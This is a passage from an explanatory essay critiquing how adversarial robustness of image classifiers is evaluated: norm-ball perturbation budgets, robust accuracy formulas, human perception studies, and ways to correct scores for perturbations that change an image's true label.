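The label y belongs to the original x, and the formula has no term for what people see in x + δ_adv. Using it therefore assumes, without a check, that 𝒪(x + δ) = y everywhere in the ball. The formula also has no term for visibility, so replacing faint noise with a conspicuous pattern within the same budget would leave the score unchanged if the model made the same mistake.

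Some definitions depend on the original's label even though they appear not to. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) counts a picture towards robust accuracy if the model classifies the clean version correctly and gives the same answer for every change within the budget. Since the clean answer was correct, this amounts to comparing each answer with the original's label. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), y is "the true label" of the original, and the altered input counts as adversarial whenever the model's answer differs from y.

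Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, point out that robust accuracy therefore measures stability rather than correctness. To measure correctness, one would have to compare f(x + δ) with 𝒪(x + δ), the label people give the altered input. A related proposal comes from Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*. He would count x′ as an adversarial example only if its true label has stayed the same and the model gets it wrong:

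𝒪(x′) = 𝒪(x) and f(x′) ≠ 𝒪(x)

The table applies these rules to a handwritten 3 after an attack.

| People see | Model answers | Usual formula | Borji's formula | Comparison with people's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Right | Not adversarial | Right |
| 3 | 5 | Wrong | Adversarial | Wrong |
| 5 | 3 | Right | Not adversarial | Wrong |
| 5 | 5 | Wrong | Not adversarial | Right |

The usual formula for robust accuracy compares the model's prediction on a perturbed input with the original label. If a perturbed 3 still looks like a 3 to people, this gives the same score as comparing the prediction with the label people would give the perturbed image. If the perturbation has turned the 3 into a 5, the usual formula counts 3 as correct and 5 as wrong. The formula is harmless if the perturbation ball contains no inputs whose label has changed, and gets worse as the number of such inputs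 grows.

The reported score also depends on how good the attack was. Nobody can search the whole ball, so an attack that finds no mistake may have missed one, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* describes how loose this bound used to be. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, on 49 published defences, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in 8.

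*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack has become the standard tool for evaluating robustness and that *RobustBench* uses it. AutoAttack makes weak attacks much less of a problem, but it doesn't distinguish a model's mistake from a perturbation that changed the input's true label.

### What a norm ball guarantees

A norm ball limits only the size of the change, as measured by that norm. Whether people notice the change, or still see the same object, depends on which values moved and in what pattern.

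Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which people would hardly notice but which is a large change by any norm for most pictures. Suppose the left half of a 224-by-224 picture is black and the right half white. Shifting it one pixel to the right turns a column of 224 pixels from white to black. With colour values from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is 255/255, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is √(224 × 3), or about 25.9. Noise that changes all 150,528 values by 8/255 has an L2 distance of only about 12.2, although many people would notice it, especially on plain black and white. They would probably miss the shift unless the two versions alternated in the same place.

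Changes of equal distance can also have very different effects on an image. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L∞ distance of 240/255. The photograph still showed a rose hip after random noise, motion blur or stronger colours, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. As with the goldfinch and the pineapple, an L∞ ball around the original contains either all four altered images or none, so it cannot allow the three harmless changes and exclude the fourth.

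They propose measuring instead how far a change moves the picture towards another class:

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u) over all u

Each u is a direction in which the true label would eventually change, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the perturbation δ moves x in that direction, and g(x, u) is the distance at which the label changes. Computing the measure exactly would require the true label of every possible input, so the paper approximates it from labelled training images. The resulting distance is meant to measure label preservation, and it can be small for heavy noise that everyone sees.

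### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look similar. It is necessary if all similar-looking pairs have a small distance, and sufficient if all pairs with a small distance look similar.

Slight shifts and rotations refute the first claim. In two 32 by 32 pixel pictures, one of a dog and one of a horse, they changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values, and at least one value changed by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures still looked much like their originals, but a classifier labelled the dog a cat and the horse a truck.

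To test the second claim, they recruited 399 people and showed each of them 25 pictures from one of three groups: unaltered, altered to mislead a model, or altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. Participants chose one of ten labels for each picture.

| Pictures and limit | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to mislead the model | Correct, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
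| MNIST, under 5% of pixels changed on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee even that the label is preserved. The digit result is the most striking, but a member of the team edited those pictures by hand while watching the model's answers, so it shows what the limit permits rather than what attack software usually does.

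The CIFAR-10 limits were also generous. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues found no established L2 limit, so they chose their own, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 28 steps per value. They accept that lower limits might be sufficient, so these figures can't be carried over to 8/255.

Other automatic measures have similar faults. The structural similarity index, which compares patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical pictures, gave 0.89 for photographs of two different animals but only 0.77 for one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) studied the smallest differences that people notice and found that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives matched people's judgements. The closest was the pixel 3-norm, which lies between L2 and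 L∞, but even its results varied considerably. Muthukumar and colleagues note that distances taken from neural networks, such as LPIPS, can themselves be attacked.

### What the researchers asked people

The fourth step also applies to the study by Sharif and colleagues. They make claims about perceptual similarity in the abstract and discussion, but their participants named objects. The researchers reasoned that two pictures must look different if separate groups of people label them differently, and probably look similar if the groups agree. The first inference is sound, but the second would count a banana beside a printed toaster patch as similar to a banana alone, since people would label both as a banana. The researchers list this problem among the study's limitations and say that testing whether an attack is inconspicuous would require a different question.

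The wording of the question can change the verdict on a single attack. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced cAdv, a recolouring attack. In that study, workers on Mechanical Turk saw a clean and an altered picture for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose cAdv's picture 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers concluded that people had a hard time telling the pictures apart. When Fazlija and colleagues later asked people to rate single pictures, the raters placed cAdv's close to "definitely modified".

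The later test used an attack with the same name, but almost everything else was different. Its participants had been told what kinds of edits to look for and had no three-second limit on viewing each picture. Their pictures also came from an attack on a model trained to resist noise, which may have needed stronger changes. The 47.6% comes from asking people which picture looks realistic, so it doesn't prove that recolouring is imperceptible, which depends on whether people can see a difference.

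Laidlaw and colleagues show how to match a defence paper's test to its claim. They wanted to defend against changes that people can't see, so they measured how often people noticed seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. They then plotted each attack's success rate against its visibility. This lets readers compare a recolouring attack with a noise attack at the same visibility, which they can't do using the attacks' norms.

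### When the scenario allows more than the ball

The fifth question often exposes the largest gap. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers by 2018 that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it within a norm limit. Most of the security-motivated papers barely discussed a real attack, and Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system.

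The test set attack, which sends unaltered pictures until one works, becomes easier when a defence lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The 2026 method with a budget of 8/255 has somewhat lower clean accuracy than the same model without it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* describes this as a common trade-off, which is reasonable if the aim is a higher score within the perturbation ball. It might be a bad trade-off for a filter whose attackers can submit anything.

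Gilmer and colleagues also tested a more realistic scenario on MNIST. To imitate a harasser, whose pictures must still show the victim, they required that an altered digit clearly show the original digit, however ugly it became. They attacked the leading MNIST defence of the time, by Madry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its L∞ budget of 0.3.

The first attack marked as foreground every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of one. It could change all other pixels by any amount, and it reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. The second attack drew a line at a random angle across the digit and queried the model, repeating this until the model made a mistake. It used no knowledge of the model or its training data and needed a median of 6 queries, about what would be expected if one random line in nine worked.

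The robustness claimed for the defence did not cover either attack, and Gilmer and colleagues call the 0% unsurprising. The experiment shows that a good score within the ball does not imply safety in the scenario. A larger ball would not have helped, because one large enough to include the altered digits would also contain other digits.

To pass the audit, the experiment would also need labels from people. The researchers relied instead on a rule for separating digit from background and on pictures that readers can inspect. This is probably enough for the background attack, since the strokes stay intact. Adding a line across a digit is riskier because a short stroke can turn a 1 into a 7, and people may agree with some of the model's "errors".

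A scenario can also support a small perturbation budget. Redgrave and Czajka, for example, argue for studying noise that a human operator would miss. Borji doubts that such an operator is usually present. A system that checks millions of faces exists so that nobody has to look at them, and an attacker can wait until no one is watching.

### What the norm ball is good for

Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, explain that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Every picture inside the ball gets the label of the original picture, so a researcher can test a model on any such picture without asking anyone to label it. This doesn't work for pictures outside the ball, which are nearly all pictures.

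A fixed perturbation budget also makes results comparable. If every paper recruited its own volunteers and chose its own viewing time, we couldn't tell whether a defence from 2026 is better than one from 2020. *RobustBench* can rank defences because it uses the same budgets, data and attacks for all of them. Borji's formula is closer to what matters, but someone has to supply the oracle label 𝒪(x′) for every altered input, and he would want experts to do it.

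A low score within a small ball is strong evidence that a model is insecure. If the perturbations preserve the true labels, every mistake the attack finds is real, and a model that fails on faint noise can hardly be secure against an attacker with fewer restrictions. A high score is weaker evidence of security, because it covers only perturbations within the ball. According to Gilmer and colleagues, by 2018 the best solutions to the toy problem of defending within the ball essentially optimised the score itself and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

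Reporting accuracy at several perturbation budgets helps. *Adversarial Frontiers* recommends plotting a model's accuracy as the permitted change grows, so that conclusions don't depend on one value of ε. Every input is still scored against the original image's label, though some inputs will have changed class at the largest budgets. Borji sketches a curve for people alongside those for models, so a reader could see where people stop recognising the images and disregard the model's score beyond that point.

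### Correcting a score for changed labels

Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 attacked inputs right, for a robust accuracy of 70%. People then label all 1,000 and find 50 whose label has changed or that nobody can read. The model's accuracy on the 950 valid inputs depends on how many of those 50 were counted as correct.

| The 50 invalid inputs | Right answers among the 950 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
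| All among the model's errors | 700 | 73.7% |
| 40 among its errors, 10 among its right answers | 690 | 72.6% |
| All among its right answers | 650 | 68.4% |

The published 70% could therefore be too low or too high. The range is 5.3 points wide, slightly more than the gain of 4.99 points that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports for one of its models on CIFAR-10. Such a gain may well be real, but we can't tell from the score alone whether changed labels account for part of it.

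Another option is to keep inputs that have clearly become something else and score them against their new label. If 30 of the 50 have a new agreed label and 20 are unreadable, dropping the 20 leaves 980 inputs. In the best case, the model was wrong on all 50 under the old labels and predicted the new label for all 30, which gives 730 right answers, or 74.5%. In the worst case, it was right on all 50 under the old labels, so it is wrong on the 30 under the new ones, which leaves 650 right answers, or 66.3%.

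Bartoldson and colleagues relabelled only the CIFAR-10 pictures that their model got wrong. Removing the 727 invalid ones would raise the model's accuracy from about 74% to about 79%, assuming every picture it got right was valid.

Researchers can estimate accuracy on valid inputs without labeling everything, but they have to sample both the inputs the model got right and the ones it got wrong. If people label 200 of the inputs it got right and find 10 invalid ones, the true share of invalid inputs in that group is probably between about 3% and 9%. A second sample, from the errors, gives the share for the other group. A single overall figure for the share of changed labels isn't enough to make this estimate.

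### What to report for each criterion

| Claim | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A test with the exact original, including identical pairs or a forced choice; the false-alarm rate or guessing rate; d′ with its uncertainty; the viewing time |
| Inconspicuous | Ratings of single inputs mixed with clean ones from the same source; the exact question; what people could compare with; an equivalence test with a margin that suits the scenario |
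| Label-preserving | People's labels for altered and clean inputs; the agreement rule; how many inputs kept, changed or lost their label; accuracy on the valid ones |
| Payload-preserving | The share of altered inputs that still work, such as programs that run or advertisements whose contact details people can read |
| Stable within a norm ball | The norm and ε; the attacks; the largest distance measured in the attacked inputs; clean accuracy; accuracy at several budgets |
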